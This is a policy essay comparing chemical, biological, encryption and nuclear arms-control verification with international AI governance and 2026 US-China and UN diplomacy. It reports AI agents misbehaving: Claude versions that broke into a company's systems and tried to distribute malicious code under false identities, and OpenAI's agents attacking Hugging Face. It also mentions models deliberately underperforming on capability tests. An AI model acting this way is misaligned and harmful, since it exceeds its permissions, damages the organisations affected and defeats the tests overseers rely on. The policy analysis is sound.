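The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997, covers a much larger industry. It bans chemicals by purpose rather than by a simple list, because many common chemicals are poisonous and chemists can always invent new ones. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming, medicine or protection against chemical weapons, and holds a type and quantity that fit that purpose. Chlorine, for example, is not on any of the convention's lists, and water companies use it in bulk, but it was a banned weapon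 when Syrian forces dropped cylinders of it on towns during the civil war.

Inspectors cannot see a purpose, so the convention has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, that tell them where to look:

- Schedule 1 covers chemicals with almost no peaceful use, such as sarin and mustard gas. A country may hold no more than one tonne of them in total, for purposes such as medical research and testing protective equipment.
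- Schedule 2 covers chemicals with limited commercial uses. One is thiodiglycol, which goes into some inks and can also be turned into mustard gas. Plants generally have to be declared if they handle more than a tonne a year, with lower limits for the most dangerous substances.
- Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in large quantities, such as phosgene, an ingredient of many plastics. The threshold for declaring a plant is 30 tonnes a year.

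Companies must also declare larger plants that make other organic chemicals, because these plants could switch production. The declarations go to national governments, which forward them to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague. Its inspectors typically visited about 240 industrial sites a year before the Covid pandemic.

Any member can also demand a "challenge inspection" at short notice, anywhere in another member's territory, although none has ever done so. Rules on *managed access* let the inspected site protect its secrets while showing that it complies. Staff may put away papers, cover equipment and log off computers. They may allow samples to be tested only for the presence of a listed chemical, and have inspectors choose rooms at random instead of seeing them all. If they withhold something, they must make every reasonable effort to show in another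 way that it is not evidence of a violation.

American chemical manufacturers at first wanted to avoid intrusive inspections, but government officials changed their minds, according to the online appendix to *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023). The industry was used to regulation at home, and by the 1990s its technology was mature enough that an inspector would find few secrets valuable to competitors. The main trade association also advised the negotiators.

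The manufacturers also had a strong commercial reason to support the treaty. It restricts trade in scheduled chemicals with countries that have not joined, and Vaynman and Volpe's RAND chapter puts the industry's potential losses from exclusion at $600 million a year. Companies also did not want to be known for resisting a ban on poison gas. In April 1997 they lobbied for ratification, and the Senate approved it by 74 votes to 26, five days before the convention took effect.

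Congress then weakened the inspections somewhat. The American law implementing the convention lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and bars inspectors from sending samples to laboratories abroad. The convention has also worked better for supervising companies than for catching governments. In 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its declared chemical weapons. The following year, according to the British government, Russian agents used an undeclared nerve agent in Salisbury.

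### The failed inspection protocol for biology

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 also defines what it bans by purpose, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union would not have accepted them, and the drafters thought checking so many laboratories would be impossibly intrusive. Vaynman and Volpe add that the United States had given up its own biological weapons as having little military value, and expected the Soviet Union to see little reason to cheat. The Soviet Union instead greatly expanded its programme and hid much of the work inside Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to make civilian medicines and vaccines.

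Inspection methods that work for uranium and for tonnes of phosgene work poorly for germs. Harris (2019) explains in *Dual Use Threats* that bacteria and viruses replicate, so a small seed stock can later produce a large amount. Most biological agents also exist in nature. Inspectors who found exactly the quantity a laboratory had declared would therefore learn very little.

From 1995, members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol to add compliance checks to the treaty. The 2001 draft would have required governments to declare their biodefence programmes, highest-security laboratories, and many vaccine plants and other production sites. Staff of a new international organisation would have made random visits to declared sites to check that the declarations were accurate. A member that suspected a violation could have requested an investigation.

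American drug companies objected above all to the random visits. A company's most valuable secret might be a strain of microbe or the method for growing it, and an inspector could carry a strain away on a swab. The companies also feared that being wrongly suspected of making germ weapons would ruin their reputations. They were more willing to accept an investigation based on evidence against a particular site.

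In July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the whole draft inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention. He said it would put national security and confidential business information at risk and do little to deter countries that wanted biological weapons. The other members did not go ahead without the United States, and the convention still has no inspection system.

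The American government also had secrets at stake. That September, The New York Times revealed several secret American biodefence projects. In one, a Pentagon agency had built a small germ factory in Nevada from ordinary commercial equipment, to find out whether a hostile group could do the same without being noticed. The factory made only harmless bacteria. The experiment supported Mahley's claim that violations would be hard to detect, but it was also the sort of work that officials would not have wanted to explain to foreign inspectors.

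### Industry support or the technology itself

Chemical companies supported inspections and drug companies opposed them. Vaynman and Volpe rely on this difference, the most obvious one between the two cases, to explain why technologies with the same ratings had different results. But the companies' attitudes came partly from the technology. Chemical manufacturers in the 1990s used well-known processes in large plants, whereas biotechnology companies were competing over new discoveries small enough to fit in a test tube.

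The design of the agreements also mattered, because a chemical company would lose customers if its country stayed out of the convention, whereas a drug company would lose almost nothing if its country rejected the protocol. Drug companies might have come to support the protocol, as chemical companies did the convention, if staying out had meant losing export markets.

Neither industry nor technology alone seems to have determined whether governments supported inspections. European drug companies used the same technology as American ones and shared many of their worries about random visits, but their governments supported the protocol. Political change had also helped the chemical negotiations, which moved much faster after Mikhail Gorbachev's government accepted challenge inspections in 1987. Vaynman herself gives domestic politics a larger role in *Enemies in Agreement* (2026). According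 to a New Books Network summary, she argues that the uncertainty created by a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible.

The most likely explanation is that the technology limited how much inspections could achieve, and politics determined whether governments thought them worthwhile. A more willing American administration could probably have secured a protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention in 2001 despite the drug companies' opposition. The protocol would still have been worse at detecting violations than the Chemical Weapons Convention.

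AI companies have more in common with drug companies than with chemical companies. Their technology changes quickly, and their main asset is information that would fit on a portable drive. A model's weights are somewhat like a drug company's seed stock, since one copy is enough to make any number of others. The computers that train and run the largest models are more like a chemical plant, because they are large, expensive and hard to move.

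### An AI cartel

Vaynman and Volpe do not think governments should give up on controlling AI. In their chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, they argue that how easily military technology can be distinguished from civilian technology is partly a matter of choice. For instance, governments put missiles in silos only to protect them from attack, but the silos also set them apart from space rockets. Governments could deliberately make military AI recognisable by running it on separate hardware, marking it with a cryptographic identifier, or requiring it to explain its decisions in ways that civilian products need not.

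An "AI cartel" of leading states and companies would set these standards and require recipients of advanced military AI to meet them. Vaynman and Volpe expect companies to join mainly for commercial reasons. Governments are major customers and can insist on certified products, and companies, like the chemical manufacturers, would rather help write the rules than be shut out. Governments can also provide enforcement that companies cannot, such as the customs checks used in the Kimberley Process, which certifies that diamonds have not financed rebel groups.

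The plan would help most with recognisable weapons such as drones and missiles, and much less with dangers in the civilian models themselves. A government could also cheat by leaving off the identifier and using a commercial model, and catching it would require the sort of inspections that the plan tries to avoid. Vaynman and Volpe also assume that companies will keep announcing their breakthroughs because publicity is good for business. That assumption was reasonable in 2025, but it is weaker now that the leading companies keep their strongest models, and some of their discoveries, to themselves.

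### A model that finds software flaws

In software security, a single product can present all these difficulties. A model such as Anthropic's Mythos can read a program's code, find a mistake that would let an intruder in, and write an *exploit*, a short program that takes advantage of the mistake. Attackers use exploits to break in, but defenders write them too, because they need to show that a flaw is real and serious before busy engineers will repair it. The attacker's work differs from the defender's only at the end, when the attacker runs the exploit on a system without the owner's permission, so converting from civilian to military use takes minutes.

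The ability is also hard to remove from an otherwise useful model, since a model that writes software well will generally be good at noticing mistakes in it. By Vaynman and Volpe's two measures, this puts it about as deep in the dead zone as a technology can be. States could still try to limit what models can do, what people do with them, or who may use them, and each kind of limit would burden ordinary customers differently.

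Under a rule on capability, states would agree that no company may build or release a model that scores above a set level on a test of finding software flaws. Inspectors could run the test without seeing the weights, although a company might train a model to do badly on purpose or not declare it. The rule would block models that are better at breaking into systems, but everybody who writes software would also lose a better programming assistant. Coe and Vaynman discuss a similar choice in the years between the world wars. The great powers could have banned all mechanised vehicles, civilian and military, and verified the ban easily, but they would have had to do without cars and lorries.

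A rule on use burdens ordinary customers the least. Most countries already forbid people to break into computers, and the Convention on Cybercrime of 2001 commits its members to have such laws and help one another enforce them. In 2023 Vaynman and Volpe suggested this approach for technologies in the dead zone, in which states would let one another possess the technology and watch for harmful behaviour. They admit that a state can then respond only after the damage is done. Attackers are often hard to identify, and many of the most capable work for governments. A company can enforce a rule on use earlier by monitoring what customers ask its model to do, but this may mean examining code that customers consider secret.

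A rule on access allows a model to exist but restricts its most dangerous abilities to approved users. Anthropic and OpenAI have both done this voluntarily. A large bank can pass the vetting, but it may be harder for a volunteer who maintains free software the bank depends on, or for a hospital in a country with poor relations with the United States. While they wait for protection, attackers may already have another model.

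Governments have already tried to control access to this kind of technology, and even an export control aimed at a narrow product nearly stopped people who defend computer systems from doing ordinary work. In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of mostly Western countries that coordinate their export controls, added "intrusion software" to their list. When the US Commerce Department proposed its own version in 2015, security companies protested that they would need export licences to tell foreign colleagues about software flaws. The United States went back to the group, which in 2017 exempted reporting flaws and responding to attacks.

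An access rule seems the best of these options for the first months after a dangerous ability appears, because it gives defenders time without taking the model away from everybody. Once an open-weight model has the same ability, states can do little except regulate its use. Verifying an access rule under a treaty would also raise a disclosure problem, because inspectors would need to see who the customers were and perhaps what they did.

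### Nuclear inspection as a model for AI

*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, argues that AI is a general-purpose technology with no close equivalent of uranium, and that nuclear comparisons raise false hopes of control and distract governments from practical rules for particular sectors. *AI and the A-bomb* (2024), by Kevin Klyman and Raphael Piliero, finds some value in the comparison but stresses that AI is much more widely useful than nuclear technology and that limits on it would be much harder to verify.

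These objections are convincing against any attempt to control AI as a whole. Aviation and medical regulators know far more about aircraft and hospitals than a new international AI agency would. But sector-specific rules work poorly for a model that can attack software in every sector, or for one that a company uses only internally. They also give one state no assurance about what another state's companies are training.

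The most detailed reply is Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), which studied how inspectors checked several kinds of nuclear agreement. Baker concluded that, with enough preparation, verifying rules on AI development that uses thousands of specialised chips need be no harder than problems nuclear inspectors had already managed. Governments would need affordable ways to check computing hardware without exposing secrets. They would also need to start with a partial inspection system that they could expand quickly if they later wanted a stronger agreement.

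Baker's approach avoids part of the distinguishability problem. An inspector cannot easily tell whether a computing centre is training a customer service assistant or a military planning system, but a limit on the size of training runs applies to both. The limit also burdens civilian users, though less than a ban on useful abilities would, since only a few companies carry out the largest runs.

Yonadav Shavit described one way of checking such a rule in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally save a *hash* of the weights they were working on, which is a short code that identifies a file without revealing its contents. The developer would keep a full account of each training run. Inspectors would examine a sample of chips and check that their hashes matched the runs the developer had declared. They could also have part of a run repeated on trusted computers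 to see whether it gave the same result. Like the sensor at the Soviet missile plant, the method is meant to let inspectors check one thing while revealing as little else as possible.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification. Some rely on security features inside AI chips or on separate devices attached to them, and others rely on people, such as whistleblowers. Overlapping layers are harder to defeat, because a government that evaded the chip-based checks would still have to keep its engineers quiet. But according to the report, some of the technology does not exist yet or has not been seriously tested.

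This work is a good answer to the claim that verification must expose a company's algorithms and data. In their chapter in Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe say only that such disclosure would *likely* be necessary, and they cite some of the technical proposals for avoiding it. The work is a weaker answer to the problem of the flaw-finding model. A limit on total computing would cover reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, since both need chips, but distillation can transfer some of a large model's abilities to a small one using much less computing. Inspectors would also have to find every large collection of chips, including any that a government had hidden.

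Companies can find out whether such inspections are tolerable before a treaty exists. Chemical manufacturers hosted trial inspections years before the Chemical Weapons Convention was finished, which taught negotiators what inspectors needed to see and companies what they could safely keep from view. Anthropic's commitment to give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have could serve a similar purpose, although it is much easier for a company to host an evaluator it has agreed to work with than an inspector from a rival state.

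## Global markets, corporate influence and diplomacy between states

Countries usually accept inspectors because they expect something in return. Chemical manufacturers supported inspections partly to keep their export markets, and most members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty wanted access to reactors and fuel. American AI companies sell to most of the world, so the United States could offer access to their products to countries that accept rules on AI. But those sales also give the companies a reason to fight rules that would lose them customers, and a country that dislikes American conditions can look for another seller.

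### Access in return for rules

Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who had worked at OpenAI, proposed "Chips for Peace" in 2024. Under the proposal, the United States and its allies, which dominate the supply chain for advanced chips, would commit to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing its benefits and keeping chips from non-members.

The commitments depend on one another. A member that restrained its own companies would fall behind any non-member that did not, so the members have to control access to chips. Countries denied chips would in turn resent the arrangement unless the members offered them a share of the benefits, so the members have to do that too.

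Nicholas Emery-Xu, Richard Jordan and Robert Trager reach a similar design in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* by first examining the weaknesses of milder approaches. Informal norms fail when a company can gain more by breaking them than it loses in reputation, and national standards fail when countries are racing. For powerful technologies with military uses, they find only one multilateral approach with a strong historical precedent. They call it "NPT+", an adapted Non-Proliferation Treaty that would leave the most advanced AI to a few states.

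Any country that accepts the rules can join O'Keefe's club, whereas NPT+ divides states into those that may have the technology and those that may not. NPT+ would probably have to compensate the excluded states much more. India refused to sign the original NPT because it objected to this division.

Either offer works only while the gap in value between the leader's product and the best alternative without conditions is larger than the cost of the rules. Suppose, with invented numbers, that American models and chips are worth 100 a year to a country, and that the safety rules and inspections cost it 30. If nobody else sells anything comparable, the country gains 70 by joining. If it can download a Chinese model worth 85 with no conditions, joining adds only 15 and still costs 30, so it stays out.

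The method worked for the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Members banned trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed out. China and India joined only after the members agreed in 1990 to set up a fund to help poorer countries pay for substitutes. But a handful of companies made most of the substitutes and charged for them.

### Rival sellers and free models

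Chinese developers give their models away, and by August 2026 Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from Hugging Face (Stan, *Hugging Face CEO*, 2026). Large American companies also want free models to remain available. In July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta signed an open letter urging the US government not to ban open-weight models, and OpenAI and Google signed later (Perrigo, *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, 2026). Anthropic did not sign. Nvidia has an obvious interest in keeping these models available, since it sells chips to anyone who wants to run a model, whoever made it.

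Chips are therefore a stronger part of an American offer than models, because even a free model needs chips to run. Yet China showed little enthusiasm for the one large offer of chips that Washington has made to it. Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, reports that the United States cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 Nvidia H200 chips each. By July, according to an American trade official, very few had been delivered, and in September Chinese customs was still blocking them. The Chinese government apparently preferred protecting its own chip industry to depending on a supplier that might cut it off again.

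China might still accept other chips. The H200 is not Nvidia's best, and Xi Jinping was asking for looser controls in the same month that his customs officers were holding up deliveries. Presumably he wanted better chips, or the machines to make them. But a government that fears dependence will put less value on any offer that the seller can withdraw, and O'Keefe's club must be able to withdraw its offer to punish members that break the rules.

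China has also set up its own international body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and China launched it a year later with 29 countries. Roytburg notes that no major Western democracy joined, and that China presented it to developing countries as a way to share AI instead of leaving it to a few American companies. Asia Times counts 28 partners besides China, mostly from the global South, and dates the agreements to a conference in Shanghai on 17 July.

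Pakistan, a founding member, told the UN Security Council in September that steps taken in the name of safety must not become "instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg reads this as a criticism of American chip controls, or of rules that would favour a few top models over open ones. Pakistan was denied nuclear technology when France withdrew from the sale of a reprocessing plant, and it later built its bomb outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Other developing countries, including many that signed the treaty, made the same complaint about nuclear technology for decades.

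The Chinese organisation resembles the benefit-sharing part of "Chips for Peace" without the exclusion. It could help an international regime if China used it to bring dozens of countries into an agreement, since they might trust a Chinese invitation more than an American one. For now, it does more to weaken the American offer, because its members have been promised another source of AI.

The United States has meanwhile assembled something like O'Keefe's coalition, but without his conditions. Pax Silica, an American-led group formed in December 2025, brings together countries important to the supply of chips and AI. At its second summit, in June 2026, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg presented a Declaration on AI Opportunity and told governments not to approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction" (IANS, *US rejects global AI governance*, 2026). Members get closer access to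 American technology, but the United States does not ask them to regulate frontier AI in return. If it later wanted safety rules, it would have to renegotiate with countries that already had the access they wanted.

### How encryption controls gave way

In the 1990s the United States had a commercial lead in encryption software and tried to use it to set international rules. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. American law classed it as a munition, and the National Security Agency wanted to keep reading foreign messages. Companies could easily export mass-market software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits, which allows about a trillion keys. Netscape therefore made a version of its web browser with strong encryption for Americans and one with weak encryption for everyone else. In 1995 a researcher in France broke a message from the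 weak version in eight days, using about 120 ordinary workstations.

Michael Vermeer's RAND study *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (2024) compares the governance of encryption, nuclear technology, the internet and genetic engineering. Of the four, encryption is the case where the government tried hardest to restrict a commercial product, and it had to give up under pressure from companies that were losing sales.

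The US government's retreat from controlling encryption took most of the 1990s. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would have provided strong encryption but let the government keep a copy of each key, and hardly anybody bought it. In 1996 the administration moved commercial encryption off the munitions list and allowed exports with 56-bit keys, on condition that companies developed a way for the authorities to recover keys. Two years later the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in 56 hours.

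By then foreign companies were selling the kinds of encryption that American companies could not freely export. Researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States in 1999. American software companies could show Congress that the export controls cost them business without keeping encryption from anyone, and more than half the members of the House sponsored a bill to end most of the controls. In September 1999 the administration announced that it would relax them. From January 2000 companies could export retail products with keys of any length to most countries after a single review.

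The diplomacy had failed earlier. In 1996 Clinton appointed a special envoy for cryptography to persuade other governments to adopt key recovery, but the following year the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, agreed guidelines that did not require it. Germany announced in 1999 that it would leave encryption unrestricted and support its own producers. Other governments had little reason to adopt a rule that protected American spying and that America's own companies opposed.

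Commerce and a court ruling both contributed to the loosening of US export controls on encryption. Online shopping needed strong encryption, and in May 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that encryption source code was a form of protected speech. The controls did some damage that outlived them. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the old, weak export-grade keys, so an attacker could trick a browser into using one.

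The encryption case fits AI models much better than chips. Models are software and capable foreign ones exist, so a company that cannot export its model will argue that the customer downloaded a Chinese one instead. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips today, whereas programmers in 35 countries could write good encryption in 1999. American chip companies also cite foreign competition, but so far their argument is weaker. Vermeer likewise treats nuclear governance as a useful guide mainly for AI that is both very dangerous and expensive to build.

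### Negotiating at home and abroad

The encryption envoy had to bargain with foreign governments while his own side was divided. The political scientist Robert Putnam described this situation in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988) as a *two-level game*. At one level, negotiators from two countries look for terms they can both accept. At the other, each has to win approval at home from a legislature, ministries or groups powerful enough to wreck the deal. Putnam calls the agreements that would win approval at home a country's *win-set*. Two countries can agree only if their win-sets overlap.

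Suppose the United States offers advanced chips to China if China accepts inspection of its largest computing centres. In this invented example, China's leaders would accept inspectors in return for at least 300,000 chips a year and Congress would approve up to 400,000, so the negotiators can settle anywhere between the two. If members of Congress who fear the Chinese military cut the maximum to 250,000, no agreement is possible, even if both presidents want one. If chip companies persuade Congress to accept 600,000, an agreement becomes more likely, though the Chinese negotiator can also hold out for more. Putnam noted that a negotiator with a small win-set can sometimes get better terms by truthfully saying that nothing else would pass at home.

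If the chip companies persuaded Washington to license 300,000 chips with no conditions, China would have what it wanted without admitting inspectors. It would then sign an inspection agreement only in return for something more, which Congress might not be willing to give. In Putnam's terms, a country that loses little by having no agreement has a smaller win-set.

Corporate pressure can therefore help or hinder an agreement, depending largely on timing. A company that lobbies for sales as part of a bargain widens the range of possible deals, but if it wins unconditional sales, its government can no longer offer them in exchange for an agreement. In December 2025, after heavy lobbying by Nvidia, Trump agreed to allow H200 sales to China in return for a quarter of the revenue, but did not ask for rules on AI. China has been reluctant to take delivery, which has preserved some of the American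 bargaining position.

AI developers have different interests from chip sellers. Leading the Future, a campaign group that investors and technology executives launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million, backs candidates who favour light national regulation of AI. Its main donors include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave his own money. By contrast, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. In November 2026, Brockman joined others in proposing that developers agree on limits to AI.

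Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, the AI news site Transformer judged that the industry's campaign groups had done poorly and pro-safety groups had done well. It found little sign that AI had decided votes outside some local contests, so the result probably owes more to a good year for Democrats than to either side's money. Still, members of Congress who watched a very expensive campaign fail may be less afraid of the next one. Transformer thinks strong AI legislation is now much more likely, though Trump would have to sign it.

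An agreement that let China buy more chips in exchange for accepting limits on AI models would give both Public First Action and the chip companies only part of what they want. Public First Action wants safeguards on AI, but it also supports export controls on chips. Chip companies want more sales to China, but they have little reason to welcome a limit on the size of training runs, which would reduce demand for their product. The chemical industry faced no such trade-off in 1997, because ratifying the Chemical Weapons Convention protected both its exports and its reputation.

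Putnam's theory also assumes a negotiator who wants an agreement, or at least does not mind one. A president who opposes international limits on AI can refuse to discuss them however large the American win-set becomes, because the Senate's power to reject treaties does not let it force a president to negotiate one.

### The executives at the Security Council

On 23 September 2026 the heads of three AI companies presented requests to governments at the UN Security Council. France, which held the Council's presidency that month, had called the meeting. In his essay *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026), the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, says he acted because of the summer's accidents. He cites the attack on Hugging Face, and also several versions of Claude that entered a company's systems without permission and tried to distribute malicious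 code under false identities, although they were supposed to have no internet access.

Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for common standards for measuring frontier models' capabilities and risks, and for a fast system for reporting and classifying accidents. He also wanted secure channels through which governments, operators of vital infrastructure and technical experts could warn one another of newly found weaknesses. He told the Council that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026).

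Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. States would then need ways to evaluate frontier models and verify one another's promises. He also asked for common tests for misuse and loss of control, and a system for notifying other countries of accidents serious enough to affect global security. Of the three executives, he came closest to asking for an international regime, because he wanted verification as well as rules.

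Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, instead asked for stronger disclosure standards, including a duty on companies to share complete *agent traces*, the step-by-step records of what an AI agent did. He argued that the greatest danger was unequal access to powerful AI, both between attackers and defenders and between a few countries and the rest. Stanciuc (2026), in *Clément Delangue tells UN Security Council open-source AI helps defenders*, recounts his main evidence, an incident in which OpenAI's agents carried out about 17,600 actions against Hugging Face's systems. When his staff tried to investigate with closed models, they were blocked by safeguards that could not distinguish defenders from attackers, so they used a version of an open-weight Chinese model.

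Each executive's requests suited his business. Hugging Face hosts open-weight models, so government restrictions on them would hurt its business. Altman and Amodei sell closed models, and Roytburg points out that a few well-funded companies could most easily meet the testing and verification rules the two men proposed. These interests do not make any of the proposals wrong. But the executives disagreed about whether safety required more openness or more control, so governments could not learn from them what the industry as a whole would accept.

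The United States rejected the larger requests the same day. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that there were no grounds for pausing the technology or limiting it through new global institutions, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti*. He said governments should develop their own expertise and cooperate by sharing good practice. Trump had told the General Assembly the day before that the United States "totally rejects" any globalist scheme to control AI, which he now calls "super intelligence" (Borenstein, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*, 2026).

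Other governments were more receptive. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* reports that Ed Miliband, Britain's foreign secretary, did not want governments to rely on technology companies for public safety, and promised to make AI central to Britain's 2027 G20 presidency. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulation, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation.

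Barrot describes the meeting as the start of a long but irreversible effort to regulate AI. That seems optimistic. The Security Council can impose binding obligations, but the United States can veto them, as the Soviet Union could veto Baruch's plan in 1946. The executives could not change this because they had no authority to commit the United States, and the official who had that authority spoke against them.

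### Three meetings between Trump and Xi

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, and their agreements on AI were much narrower than the executives had requested. At the first meeting, in Beijing from 13 to 15 May, they concentrated on trade. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) does not mention AI. It announces two new boards to manage trade and investment, a Chinese order for 200 Boeing aircraft, and annual purchases of at least $17 billion of American farm products. It also says that China will address American concerns about rare earths, a group of metals needed for magnets and electronics.

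The two leaders had discussed AI, however. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* says they touched on it lightly and that neither government's summary explicitly mentioned technological competition. Stan reports that they discussed shared safety standards but reached no agreement, and that the American trade representative said chip controls never came up. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) adds that they agreed to start talks between their governments. These would be the first under Trump, though the Biden administration held a round in Geneva in 2024.

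The September visit to Washington produced the first written results. Both governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) places these seventh on China's list, after tariffs and drug enforcement. The White House said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese list uses "AI" throughout.

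Neither government explained what counted as an incident. It was also unclear what each country would tell the other (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the countries would use their dialogue to prevent misuse and abuse of AI (Guangming Online, *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship*, 2026). Kratsios wrote that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026).

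Before the September talks, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too. "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" he added, referring to the Department of Justice. A few hours later, Xi stood beside him and said that AI must always remain under human control.

They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC afterwards that they had agreed it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but had not defined "minimum" (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). In the same week he said he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more specific, saying both leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

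That goes further than a 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. But Bessent described no way to verify it, and armed forces could comply by having an officer approve whatever a machine recommended. It also requires little of either country, because generals usually want to keep the decision to start a war in human hands.

### What brought the two governments to talk

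The companies may have helped prompt the two governments to act. Amodei and Altman asked for a system for reporting AI accidents, and three days later the governments announced a channel for incidents. Roytburg notes that Bessent's proposal closely resembled Amodei's.

The dates do not support a direct link. Bessent had worked on the channel with Chinese officials the weekend before the Security Council met. Trump and Xi had agreed in May to hold talks on AI, two months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Executives may have pressed for talks in private, and some travelled to Beijing for the May summit. But the best known of them, Jensen Huang, then head of Nvidia, and Tim Cook of Apple, sold chips and phones and had no obvious reason to seek rules for frontier models. Stan reports that Beijing dismissed the AI companies' proposal for a slowdown as fearmongering, which would be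 odd if it were following their lead.

The companies influenced diplomacy more through what they built than through what they asked for, though none of them intended its work as diplomacy. Anthropic announced Mythos five weeks before the Beijing summit, and officials in Washington were soon drafting an order on reviewing such models. According to the Washington Examiner, the September talks were meant to address the risks of increasingly powerful frontier models and the tensions caused by competition. The attack on Hugging Face then gave both governments an example of the kind of accident they might need to explain to each other.

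The other reading is that states pursued their own interests and reached an agreement on AI as part of a larger bargain over trade. Bessent, who led the American side on AI, is the Treasury Secretary, and his Chinese counterpart, Vice Premier He Lifeng, also handles trade. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) describes the incident channel alongside a two-month extension of the trade truce and Chinese purchases of at least 10 million tonnes of American coal. Some of these commitments may have been made in exchange for others.

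AI commitments and trade concessions did not move together, though, which they should have done if the commitments had been made in return for the concessions. The largest trade package, in May, included no written commitment on AI. In November the leaders agreed on human control of military decisions without completing their tariff deal. Three days earlier the Commerce Department had tightened its chip controls, including on overseas computing centres that Chinese customers rent. China still agreed, although it had asked for those controls to be loosened.

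State interests explain the talks better than trade does. Neither Washington nor Beijing wants to mistake the other's runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack, and a communication channel reduces that risk while requiring them to give up almost nothing. Asia Times reports another explanation from Chinese commentators, who say Washington wanted talks because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand. If American officials did see China as closer to an equal, that would fit the earlier suggestion that parity makes bargaining easier. But they kept saying publicly that they intended to stay ahead, and Bessent called the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

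Berkowitz mentions that some people have compared the incident channel to the Cold War "red telephone". The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. They signed a partial ban on nuclear tests that August and the Non-Proliferation Treaty five years later. The hotline shows that rivals sometimes start with a modest measure, although it limited no weapons and should not be credited with the later treaties.

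In 2026, Trump and Xi agreed only to things that governments could do themselves. Governments command the armed forces that are supposed to keep humans in charge, and they can answer each other's calls. The two leaders did not agree on a limit to training, a common test or a rule on releasing models, all of which would have required them to restrict companies. Private ownership may be part of the reason, but it was hardly the main obstacle in Washington that year. The heads of two leading American AI companies had publicly asked for shared standards, and one had also asked for verification, but their own government turned them down.
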